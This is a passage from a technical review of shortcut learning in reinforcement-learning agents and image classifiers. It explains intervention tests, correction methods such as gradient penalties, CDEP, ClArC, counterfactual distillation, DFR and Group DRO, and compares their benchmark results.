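The agent also had a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and helps train the policy. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Gradient maps of the estimate highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin. When the wall was permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent passed through it. Someone relying on these maps would probably have concluded that the agent was seeking the wall. The critic did value the wall, but the policy was not seeking it. A tendency to move right may not correspond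 to any object that a map could highlight.

Placing the coin in a random position in 2% of training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. These results show that the moved-coin test is fair, because similar agents can pass it.

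### ReCCoVER: checking that the altered task is possible

An agent may fail an intervention test because the change made success impossible. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) checks for this by testing other policies, which learned without certain features, in the same altered situation. If one of them succeeds where the original fails, the task is possible, and one of the features it lacks was probably misleading the original. If they all fail, the change may have made the task unsolvable.

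The method has four steps:

1. Find critical states, where the agent's expected future reward is higher than in any state it could reach with its next action. These are often moments when it is about to complete part of the task.
2. Change one feature at a time in each critical state, and keep only the changes that produce a rare situation. The method scores a situation as 1/√n, where n is the number of times it occurred in recorded play, and gives unseen situations a score of 1. The study required a score above 0.9. A situation seen twice scores 0.71, so only those seen at most once qualified.
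3. Train a single network to act with different subsets of the features, by hiding a random selection in each training episode.
4. Run the original policy and these alternatives from each altered state for a few steps, and flag the state if an alternative earns much more reward.

The first test used a taxi that collects a passenger and drives to a destination on a 5 × 5 grid. Gajcin and Dusparic added a description of the passenger that normally indicated the destination. They scrambled the destination during training so that the policy would learn to use this description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and flagged 4, one for each possible destination. In all four, the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination does not yet matter.

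In the second test, an agent waits behind another car at a traffic light. Gajcin and Dusparic trained it to copy the other car and ignore the light. When they made the other car drive through a red light, the agent followed and received a penalty of 10. A policy without access to the other car's action stopped and received only the usual penalty of 1 per step.

At a green light, the agent needs to know what the car ahead is doing to avoid hitting it, so simply deleting the other car's action would not be a good repair. The same feature can be core in one state and misleading in another. Gajcin and Dusparic instead trained a new policy to ignore the other car's action only at a red light, and ReCCoVER flagged none of its critical states. However, they also trained this policy with a car that sometimes ran red lights, and that experience alone might have been enough to correct the shortcut.

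These experiments show that ReCCoVER can find shortcuts that researchers have planted, but not how well it finds unknown ones. Each added feature doubles the number of possible feature subsets. The taxi's five features allow 32, but the study used only four, which the researchers chose by hand. They also had to work out for themselves which parts of the task each flagged state represented. For an agent that plays from pixels, someone would first have to define the features.

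### Designing a fair intervention test

A fair test starts with a specific prediction about behaviour, as Atrey and colleagues recommend for claims based on maps. In Pong, the prediction might be that when the ball and the opponent's paddle are at different heights, the agent will move towards the paddle's height. A researcher could save moments from ordinary games when the ball is approaching, move only the opponent's paddle, and record which way the agent goes. The agent's direction is better evidence than the final score, because a confused agent would also lose points but would not be expected to follow the paddle.

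The altered positions should be ones that occur in normal play, so that only their combination is new. Putting the cue in conflict with the core feature is more informative than removing it. Suppose an agent can use either the ball or the opponent's paddle to decide where to move. It might play well with either one hidden, so a researcher who removed one at a time would find no reliance on either. If the two indicate different heights, the agent has to favour one or compromise between them. Removal can also accidentally introduce a cue. If an agent receives coordinates, a hidden object may still need a placeholder value, which the agent could treat as a real position.

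The researcher also needs a control, a similar change to something that should not matter. Suppose an agent scores 18 in the original game, −15 when the cue is misleading and 14 after the control change. The unfamiliar screen alone probably accounts for about 4 points of the 33-point drop, which leaves about 29 for the cue. No control matches the main change exactly, so it helps to try several.

Researchers can also check whether success is still possible in the altered game. Human players can show that it is, but an agent with the same design, trained on varied versions of the game, is a closer comparison. If that agent also fails, the original agent's failure is weak evidence of a shortcut. Where an agent can succeed by accident, as in CoinRun, researchers should also measure how often an agent that ignores the core feature would succeed.

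Researchers need to test agents from several training runs, because agents with similar scores may rely on different cues. They should alter states from different phases of the game, since a feature may be misleading in only some phases. They should also record where the agent's reward comes from, so that they do not mistake removing a loophole for removing a spurious cue.

*JAXtari* (2026) makes such tests easier to run by rebuilding Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules and objects directly, without finding the right values in a console's memory. Easy editing also makes it tempting to train on every available variation. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents could overfit to HackAtari's particular changes as the benchmark becomes popular. Anyone who plans to correct an agent, for example with human masks or gaze, should therefore keep some variations out of both training and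 tuning, including some that alter cues the correction did not target.

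## How can a classifier be trained not to rely on the wrong features?

The simplest way to stop a model from using a spurious cue is to delete the cue from its input, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent in Pong. This is harder with photographs, because an opaque watermark hides the pixels underneath it and a colour cast changes every pixel. Developers could discard all the training images that contain the cue, but Anders and colleagues point out that those images also contain useful features, which matters when data are scarce. Most correction methods therefore keep the images. Some methods penalise reliance on the cue or remove its trace inside the network, while others train the network more on cases where the cue is misleading.

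### The right-reason penalty

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, train a classifier to give correct answers while staying insensitive to inputs that people have marked as irrelevant. A person supplies a mask A, in which Aₙⱼ is 1 if input j should not matter in image n, and 0 otherwise. The training loss has three terms:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

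The left term is the usual classification loss. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so this term is small when the network gives the correct class a high probability ŷ. The middle term is the right-reason penalty. It takes the gradient of the log probabilities with respect to each input, and the mask keeps only the gradients at forbidden inputs. Squaring them penalizes positive and negative gradients alike. The right term is weight decay, which discourages large values of the network's weights θ. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalty and the weight decay.

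Ross and colleagues considered training the classifier to have large gradients on relevant inputs instead, but decided against it because a confident classifier can legitimately have small gradients there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also chose to penalize large gradients on irrelevant inputs rather than ban them, because people may draw masks imprecisely.

A linear model shows how the penalty works. Suppose the model predicts w₁c + w₂s, where c is the core feature and s is the spurious cue. In training, both equal 1 and the right answer is also 1. The loss is half the squared error plus a little weight decay:

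½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + ½ · 0.1(w₁² + w₂²)

Any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the data do not determine how much the model should use each feature. Weight decay favours an even split, because it penalises two medium-sized weights less than one large one. Setting the derivatives to zero gives both weights the value 1/2.1, or about 0.476.

Now suppose somebody masks the cue. The gradient of the prediction with respect to s is w₂, so a penalty of strength 1 adds ½ · 1 · w₂² to the loss. The derivatives are zero when

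(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + 0.1w₁ = 0

(w₁ + w₂ − 1) + 1.1w₂ = 0

These equations give w₁ = 11w₂, so w₁ is about 0.840 and w₂ about 0.076. The prediction on the training data falls only slightly, from 0.952 to 0.916. If the cue disappears, however, the corrected model predicts 0.840, compared with only 0.476 for the original.

The cue keeps some weight because weight decay still favours splitting the weight between the cue and the other feature. A penalty of strength 10 would reduce w₂ to about 0.009. Without weight decay, even a weak penalty would reduce w₂ to zero, since the model could fit the data perfectly with w₁ = 1.

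Gradients describe only the effect of small changes, so a deep network might have a gradient near zero at the masked pixels and still respond when a whole watermark appears. Gradients can also vanish when the classifier is very confident. Anders and colleagues add that a low penalty does not guarantee a real correction, because a network's maps can change without its predictions changing.

Choosing λ₁ is also difficult. Developers normally choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, but if those data contain the same cue, a model that uses it may score highest. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the classification loss are about the same size. With a much stronger penalty, their classifier did no better than random guessing.

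The method works even when only some images have masks. Ross and colleagues made tiny pictures that a network could classify by either of two rules, one based on the four corner pixels and the other on three pixels in the top row. Without a penalty, the network always learned the corner rule. To make it switch, they had to mask the corners in about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some masked pictures. Over a wide range of penalty strengths, the network used a mixture of the two rules.

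Ross and colleagues also propose a version for when nobody knows what to mask. They train a network, mask the inputs with the largest gradients, train another network, and repeat. An expert then chooses among the networks. They tested this on Decoy MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicates the digit. One round of masking restored normal accuracy, but by the last round some networks had started using the patches again.

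### Penalising contributions with CDEP

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, penalise how much a group of inputs contributes to the output instead of how sensitive the output is to them. Their method is contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP). The user chooses a group of inputs, such as the pixels of a sticking plaster. As the image passes through the network, the method splits the values in each layer into a part β that comes from the group and a part γ that covers everything else. The β that reaches the output is the group's score, and the training loss gains a penalty:

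λ Σ |β(group) − target|

The target is usually zero. In the linear example, the cue's β is w₂s, whereas the gradient is w₂. When an image lacks the cue (s = 0), β is zero, so the CDEP penalty is also zero, but the gradient penalty still applies.

CDEP also needs fewer computing resources in some settings. Training with a gradient penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. Contextual decomposition needs only a forward pass, and developers can freeze the early layers and retrain just the last few.

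The user has to supply the groups and their targets, but can sometimes write a rule to find the groups. Rieger and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions in which a coloured patch appeared in about half of the benign cases and none of the malignant ones. Their program divided each photograph into segments and marked those whose colour differed substantially from typical white skin. Such a rule could miss a patch close to that colour or mark darker skin as irrelevant.

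Training with a target can also make a model rely more on a feature. Rieger and colleagues trained models to predict whether defendants would reoffend. An ordinary model wrongly flagged 47% of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the model barely helped, with rates of 44% and 23%, because other features such as age were distributed differently in the two groups. Using CDEP to make the model rely more on race and its interactions with other features lowered the rates to 39% and 20%. Deleting a feature therefore does not necessarily remove the problem associated with it.

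### Finding the cue's direction inside the network

A mask requires the cue to have a location. Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that Anders and colleagues introduced, instead represents the cue as a direction in the network's activations, the values that its neurons compute for an image. Finding the direction takes three steps:

1. Collect images of a single class, some with the cue and some without. People can label them, or use SpRAy to suggest the labels.
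2. Run the images through the network and record the activations in one layer, usually a late one. Each image becomes a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.
3. Find the direction v that leads from the points without the cue to the points with it.

The images should come from one class because otherwise the direction would also include differences in the core features.

Anders and colleagues found the direction by training a linear classifier to separate the two sets of points and using its weights. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) shows that these weights often point in the wrong direction. Suppose one neuron responds to the cue plus some noise, and another responds only to the same noise. Adding the cue changes only the first neuron, so the true direction is (1, 0). But the best way to detect the cue is to subtract the second neuron's activation from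 the first's, which cancels the noise. The classifier's weights therefore point along (1, −1), 45 degrees from the true direction.

Dreyer and colleagues instead use the covariance between the activations and the cue label. For a yes-or-no label, this covariance points along the difference between the average activations with and without the cue. In VGG-16, a standard image network, this direction had a cosine similarity of over 0.9 with the average change in activations produced by adding the cue (1 is a perfect match). The directions from linear classifiers and similar regression methods scored below 0.6.

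**Projecting the direction out.** Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) inserts a step into the network that gives every image the same amount of the cue:

a′ = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here a is the image's activation, v has length 1, I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation of images without the cue. If v is (0, 1) and the second coordinate of z is 1, an activation of (3, 5) becomes (3, 1). Later layers can no longer use differences along v, and the network may not need retraining. A related method, A-ClArC, adds the cue to every image's activations and then retrains the later layers, so that the cue no longer distinguishes the classes.

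P-ClArC assumes that every other feature the network needs lies at right angles to v. If a core feature shifts the activation by (0.8, 0.6), the projection leaves only (0.8, 0), so the feature loses a fifth of its strength. The damage can be far worse in practice. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' tests on skin lesions, accuracy on images without the cue fell from 84.2% to 19.7%.

The projection also affects every class. Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to photographs of tench, a kind of fish, so that a network would learn to use them. Timestamps are irrelevant to identifying tench, but related features help the network recognise digital clocks. P-ClArC suppressed these features for both classes, which made the network worse at recognising clocks and similar objects.

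**Penalising sensitivity along the direction.** Dreyer and colleagues' own method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), leaves the activations alone and retrains the later layers with an extra penalty:

L = classification loss + λ(∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

The function f turns the activations into a score for each class, and m is a list of numbers that selects the classes to correct. The gradient multiplied by v measures how fast the selected scores change when the activations move slightly in the cue's direction. If c and s in the linear example were activations and v were (0, 1), this penalty would be w₂², the same as before.

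Setting m to 1 for tench and 0 for every other class corrects only the tench score, so the network can still use digits to recognise clocks. To correct all classes, Dreyer and colleagues found that giving each class a random value of 1 or −1 for each image worked better than setting every value to 1. This is probably because opposite effects can cancel out when every value is 1. If the cue raises one score by 1 and lowers another by 1, their sum does not change and the penalty is zero. If the two classes have opposite signs in m, the weighted sum changes by 2 and the penalty is 4.

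RR-ClArC depends heavily on the accuracy of v. Suppose that in the linear example v is (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). With the same penalty strength, the weights become 0.743 for the core feature and −0.057 for the cue. The prediction on the training data drops from 0.916 with the correct direction to 0.686. The penalty has suppressed part of the core feature and made the cue count slightly against the right answer.

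Developers also have to freeze all the layers up to the one where they measured the direction v, because retraining those layers would make v out of date. If the frozen layers never learned the core feature well, RR-ClArC cannot fix that.

All the ClArC methods can use a yes-or-no label for each image, which is much less work than drawing a mask. But they also need at least one class that has images both with and without the cue.

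### Generating images that contradict the cue

Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds training images in which the cue is misleading. The method first appeared in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), and Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, developed it further. It works as follows:

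1. For each training image, a generative model produces a counterfactual, which is a realistic edit that changes the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher compares the two images and judges whether the edit changed the feature that defines the class.
3. If it did not, the classifier must have responded to something else. The edited image joins the training data with its original label.
4. If the edit did change the defining feature, the developers discard it.
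5. They retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset and repeat the process if necessary.

Suppose a classifier has to recognise blond hair, and nearly all the blond people in its training data are women. The generative model edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier's output changes to "not blond", and the edited picture shows a blond man. The teacher labels this picture "blond" because the hair is still blond, and the picture is added to the training data with that label.

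In this way, CFKD adds images to the rare groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* uses training sets of 800 images in which the cue matches the class 98% of the time. Each class has 392 images that fit the pattern and only 8 that contradict it. If half of the 392 each produced a useful counterfactual, the group of 8 would grow to 204. Bender and colleagues found that CFKD can work even when no training image contradicts the pattern, where the ClArC methods may have no direction to measure.

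The teacher needs to know what defines the class but does not need to know the cue in advance. This is a major advantage in a task Bender and colleagues took from toxicity testing, in which a classifier has to distinguish primordial from growing follicles in images of rat ovaries. The correct criterion is the arrangement of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and size alone would correctly classify 82% of the 1,507 images. A relevance map that highlights the follicle cannot show whether the classifier is using the follicle's size or the arrangement of its cells. A counterfactual that only enlarges the follicle makes it obvious to a biologist that the classifier is using size.

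A person may have to judge thousands of image pairs, however. In most of their experiments, Bender and colleagues instead used an "oracle" teacher, a second network trained on data without the artificial spurious correlation. Developers who had such data could often train their classifier on it directly, so these experiments show what CFKD can do with a very good teacher. A human teacher also improved the classifier in a simple test with coloured squares. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's performance to chance, so the benefit comes from the teacher's judgements and not just from having more images.

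The teacher's answers also help developers decide when to stop retraining. Bender and colleagues measure feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals on validation images that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. If the teacher accepts 30 of 100 before retraining and 90 of 100 afterwards, the classifier probably relies more on the core feature than it did, an improvement that ordinary validation accuracy might not show.

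CFKD fails if the generative model cannot produce useful edits. The model may add noise that changes the classifier's prediction but means nothing to a person, or it may keep changing one feature and never reveal another. Training a good generative model also takes data and computing power. The method is harder to use with many classes because each counterfactual covers only a change from one class to another.

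### Two baselines that use no explanations

Researchers often compare these methods with two others that require group labels instead of relevance maps, directions or counterfactuals. Group labels record each image's class and whether it contains the cue. People can label almost any cue they know about, including a watermark, a hospital or a person's gender. They have to divide a continuous cue, such as brightness, into categories.

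Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has already learned to detect the core feature but gives the cue too much weight in its last layer. Developers therefore retrain only that layer, using a dataset with the same number of images from every group, preferably images the network has not seen before.

In the linear example, a balanced dataset might contain all four combinations of c = ±1 and s = ±1 equally often, with the right answer always equal to c. Minimising the average loss then gives w₁ = 1/1.1, or about 0.909, and w₂ = 0. The model needs no penalty on the cue because the cue no longer helps predict the right answer.

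The smallest group limits the size of the balanced dataset. If that group has 8 images, a balanced dataset with four groups can have only 32, which may not represent the variety within each group. Each additional yes-or-no cue doubles the number of groups. DFR also fails if the earlier layers never learned the core feature, since DFR does not change those layers.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the network to do well on whichever group it currently handles worst:

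minimise over θ: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose the average loss is 0.1 on 784 images that fit the pattern and 2.0 on 16 that contradict it. The overall average is only 0.138, so ordinary training can reach a low average loss without improving on the 16. Group DRO is designed to reduce the 2.0. It trains on all the groups at every step but gives more weight to those whose past losses have been high.

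A large network can get around this by memorising the 16 images, which makes its training loss low in every group even though it still relies on the cue for new images. To prevent this, developers use strong weight decay and stop training early. They can also add C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant they choose. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 for a group of 8 and 0.05 for a group of 392, so the small group gets more weight. Group DRO needs group labels for all the training and validation images, whereas DFR needs them only for the balanced dataset.

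### A watermark in the corner and a change of colour

A watermark that always appears in the same corner is easy to mask, because one mask works for every image and the corner seldom contains anything needed for classification. Colour is much harder to mask, because the pixels that show an object's colour also show its shape.

Rieger and colleagues tested both kinds of cue on handwritten digits. On Decoy MNIST, where the cue is a grey patch in the corner, the gradient penalty raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 99.0%, and CDEP raised it to 97.2%. The researchers then gave each digit its own colour in training and inverted the colours in the test. Accuracy was 0.2% both with no penalty and with the gradient penalty, and 31.0% with CDEP, compared with 10% for guessing.

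CDEP partly succeeded because Rieger and colleagues recognised that a single pixel can reveal a digit's colour but not its shape, and so penalised the contributions of individual pixels. Converting the images to greyscale would have solved the problem completely, as they acknowledge, but that works only when colour is never a core feature.

Methods that use a direction can represent a diffuse cue more easily than a mask can. Dreyer and colleagues brightened some X-rays of children's hands so that brightness indicated an age group. A mask for brightness has to cover the whole image, including the bones. In VGG-16, the gradient penalty left accuracy on brightened X-rays at 49.8%, whereas RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7%. The gradient penalty helped with the timestamp, which has a definite location, but less than RR-ClArC did.

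The generative models that CFKD relies on can also fail when the cue is diffuse. When the cue was a watermark on pictures of faces, Bender and colleagues got almost the same average group accuracy with an older generative method, ACE (79.4%), as with their preferred one, SCE (79.6%). When the cue was background brightness or the staining of a tissue sample, ACE produced no improvement, while SCE still worked. One reason is that some older methods favour edits to only a few pixels.

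According to *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026), SCE has a related weakness. It can change features one at a time only if they occupy different parts of the image. The paper's alternative, DiDAE, edits the image's representation inside a large pretrained network. It moves the representation along one direction at a time, chosen from a dictionary in which each direction ideally represents one concept. A decoder then turns the edited representation back into an image.

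This also makes the job easier for the teacher, who can judge a whole direction from a set of before-and-after pictures. With 10 directions, 3 classifiers and 100 counterfactuals per direction, the teacher makes 10 judgements instead of 3,000.

The researchers tried DiDAE on a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. They ranked the directions by how often an edit changed the classifier's prediction, counting only edits that had moved the image in the intended direction. One high-ranking direction was automatically labelled "tracks". The pictures showed that it represented a central view down a receding track, not rails in general, so a teacher who saw only the label would have misunderstood the cue. The teacher marked the direction as spurious. DiDAE still needs a dictionary that separates the cue from the core feature. If a direction mixes the two, a single judgement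 about it would mislabel many images.

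## Do corrected classifiers generalise better?

Corrected classifiers usually do better than uncorrected ones on images where the cue is misleading, but the gain varies widely between datasets and methods. Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender compared five correction methods under difficult conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. DFR and Group DRO use only group labels. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC also use a direction inside the network that represents the cue, and CFKD adds counterfactual images to the training data.

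### Five datasets with few counterexamples

| Dataset | What the classifier should judge | Spurious cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Whether a small square is dark or bright | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Whether tissue contains breast cancer metastases | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
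| Follicles | Whether an ovarian follicle is primordial or growing | Size of the follicle |

The first four datasets each have two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue agrees with the class in 98% of images, so two of the four combinations of class and cue are rare. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values of the cue and the other is split 98 to 2, so only one combination is rare. Each version has 800 training images and 200 validation images, of which each rare combination has 8 and 2. Follicles has 1,507 images and keeps its natural correlation between size and class. There are nine cases in total.

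The test sets for the artificial cases are much larger. The one for CelebA Smiling, for example, has 4,850 images per group. Delzer and Bender report the average accuracy over the four groups and the worst group's accuracy. A classifier that used only the cue would be right on 98% of new images from a symmetric version, but it would score 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two. The uncorrected classifier for symmetric Squares came close to this, scoring 97.5% on the validation images, but on the test images its average group accuracy was 51.1% and its worst-group accuracy was 1.8%.

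### Results with correct group labels

The table gives average group accuracy on the test images, with worst-group accuracy in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Case | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 (1.8) | 52.1 (4.8) | 61.3 (50.3) | 78.6 (37.3) | 79.6 (53.6) | 94.5 (88.3) |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 (12.0) | 73.9 (50.0) | 77.1 (58.8) | 85.2 (63.0) | 92.4 (81.0) | 91.5 (78.0) |
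| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 (7.3) | 57.5 (34.1) | 56.3 (4.8) | 65.9 (27.6) | 68.7 (32.6) | 79.6 (51.2) |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 (1.0) | 58.2 (1.5) | 64.0 (42.7) | 65.6 (14.3) | 80.5 (65.4) | 86.6 (84.4) |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 (38.2) | 73.1 (35.8) | 73.0 (39.4) | 74.4 (38.8) | 74.5 (55.8) | 79.1 (52.1) |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 (40.6) | 76.9 (41.8) | 77.2 (43.0) | 77.1 (55.8) | 78.6 (66.1) | 87.2 (67.9) |
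| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 (9.2) | 63.2 (23.0) | 72.6 (53.9) | 72.1 (62.6) | 81.3 (68.7) | 78.7 (45.9) |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 (42.1) | 81.8 (60.5) | 81.0 (75.6) | 81.5 (65.3) | 75.1 (54.9) | 75.4 (36.2) |
| Follicles | 72.5 (48.1) | 82.7 (70.8) | 79.2 (66.7) | 76.6 (66.7) | 79.8 (66.7) | 83.9 (66.7) |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases and the second highest in two others. Over all nine cases, it raised average group accuracy by a mean of 19 percentage points, compared with 14 for RR-ClArC, 11 for P-ClArC, 7 for Group DRO and 4 for DFR.

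The largest gains were on symmetric Squares, where RR-ClArC raised the average from 51.1% to 79.6% and CFKD raised it to 94.5%. Squares is an unusually simple task, since brightness defines both the core feature and the cue. On CelebA Blond, where the cue is a person's gender, only CFKD raised the average by more than 2.4 points.

Correction can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some groups. On symmetric Blond, DFR slightly raised the average but lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.2% to 35.8%. On symmetric Squares, Group DRO improved the rare groups partly at the expense of the common ones. It raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to 50.3%, but its average was only 61.3%. Since both rare groups scored at least 50.3%, the two common groups averaged at most 72.3%, whereas the uncorrected classifier was right on nearly all examples in those groups.

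The usual ranking was reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17. DFR did best, neither RR-ClArC nor CFKD improved average accuracy, and CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. Some of CFKD's counterfactuals changed the cells and others changed the colour cast. The images looked plausible to anyone but a pathologist, and Delzer and Bender could not work out from inspecting them what had gone wrong.

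On Follicles, the only dataset with a naturally occurring correlation, CFKD beat DFR by just 1.2 points. The test set is a tenth of the data, which leaves about a dozen images in the smallest group. Classifying one more of those images correctly would raise the average by about 2 points, so the two methods are effectively tied.

### What happens when SpRAy supplies the labels

CFKD needs no group labels, but the other four methods had received perfect ones, which developers seldom have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy, which clusters relevance maps. They could not obtain usable labels for either version of the hair-colour task, for asymmetric Smiling or for symmetric Camelyon17, which left five cases.

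The labels were better when the cue was simpler. On Squares, they were almost perfect. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 images into a rare group that actually had 10 members, and only 20% of those images belonged there. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used SpRAy to find a source tag that was either present or absent, but every image in the Smiling dataset had a watermark and only its opacity varied.

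SpRAy sometimes picked out a different feature. In CelebA Blond, it tended to group images by background colour instead of gender. In Camelyon17, it separated out images with a black bar across part of the picture, which by chance occurred in only one class. These may have been shortcuts that nobody had planted, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this.

Even the usable labels took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never matched the true groups, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions, tried many settings, and drew the clusters by hand. They also knew which cue to look for, and developers who didn't would probably get worse labels.

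The next table shows how average group accuracy changed when SpRAy's labels replaced the correct ones.

| Case | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
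| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most results got worse. On Follicles, RR-ClArC fell below the uncorrected classifier's 72.5%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, all four methods still raised the average a little, but only DFR raised worst-group accuracy. The other three lowered it from 42.1% to between 32.2% and 38.6%.

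### Why two validation images are not enough

Label errors cannot explain all of these changes. SpRAy's labels for asymmetric Squares were at least 98% accurate in every group, yet P-ClArC's result fell by 9 points. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC did 7 points better with SpRAy's labels than with the correct ones. Delzer and Bender attribute the changes mainly to the validation data, which they used to choose among the many classifiers that each method can produce.

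In a symmetric version, the two rare groups have four validation images between them. A classifier that is right on half of all rare images has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. If developers try 50 such classifiers and their errors are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one will do so. A better classifier that is right on 80% of rare images has only a 41% chance of getting all four right, so the developers could easily choose a worse one.

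Several of the study's results fit this explanation. On Follicles, the researchers used the validation data to choose a P-ClArC model that scored 76.6% on the test. The same settings with a different way of calculating the cue's direction would have given 81.1%. When they ranked RR-ClArC models for symmetric Smiling using SpRAy's labels, the top model scored 57.0% on the test, while the twelfth did about as well as the best model trained with correct labels. SpRAy's labels were good enough to train a good model, but errors in the validation labels led the researchers to choose a worse one.

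RR-ClArC is especially vulnerable because it has many settings. Delzer and Bender varied the layer, the form of the penalty and its strength, which ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Small adjustments could change the results drastically, and settings that worked on one dataset could fail on another. DFR and Group DRO have few settings, so a poor model has fewer chances to be selected by luck. For CFKD, the researchers mostly kept the default settings and decided when to stop training by feedback accuracy, which does not depend on group labels.

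### How the design affected DFR and CFKD

The small datasets put DFR at a particular disadvantage. It works best with images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender did not want to give one method extra data or train all the classifiers on less. They reused training images instead, with only 32 for each dataset except Follicles.

In most cases, the network had already memorised those 32 images, which left DFR with almost nothing to correct. With the usual classification loss, the gradient for the correct class's score is the predicted probability minus 1. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the gradient is −0.001, which is 500 times weaker than at a probability of 0.5. By contrast, Follicles provided 93 images per group, and the network initially got only 81.6% of them right. DFR raised average group accuracy there by 10 points. Group DRO probably had the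 same problem as DFR, because the researchers applied it to networks that had already finished training, whereas developers normally use it from the start.

CFKD, however, used information from outside the small dataset, because its teacher was again an oracle network trained on balanced data. The comparison therefore does not show that CFKD uses the same information better than the other methods do. CFKD also made four counterfactuals for each training and validation image, so a human expert acting as the teacher would have had to review about 4,000 per dataset in most cases.

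Bender also co-developed CFKD, as first author of *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, and Delzer co-authored the later paper by Bender and colleagues. They openly report that CFKD failed on Camelyon17, but researchers who did not help develop CFKD need to confirm its lead. The study also trained only one uncorrected classifier per case, always a ResNet-18, so it does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

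### When simpler methods do as well

Other comparisons suggest that developers can often get most of the benefit from simple changes to the training data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. In the training data, the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. When the researchers reversed this correlation in the test data, a classifier trained in the ordinary way had an AUROC of 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Rebalancing the training data, by showing the network the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis more often, raised this to 84%. The best of the specialised methods, which try to separate features of the disease from those of the patient's sex inside the network, reached 85%. Two of these methods reached only 49% without rebalancing.

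The specialised methods helped more on retinal scans, where the cue was an artificial filter. With the correlation reversed, ordinary training scored 74%, rebalancing 90%, and rebalancing plus one of the specialised methods 98%.

Ordinary training can be good enough when the cue is weaker. In a task with handwritten digits, Müller and Berens varied how strongly the cue, the thickness of the writing, correlated with the class. None of the methods improved substantially on ordinary training until the cue matched the class more than about 85% of the time.

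An ordinarily trained network may also contain the right information but combine it badly. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, studied classifiers that detect a collapsed lung in X-rays. The cue is a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Their ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.23 on images where the drain was misleading. Without retraining the network, they adjusted its scores separately for images with and without a drain, as though the condition were equally common in both groups.

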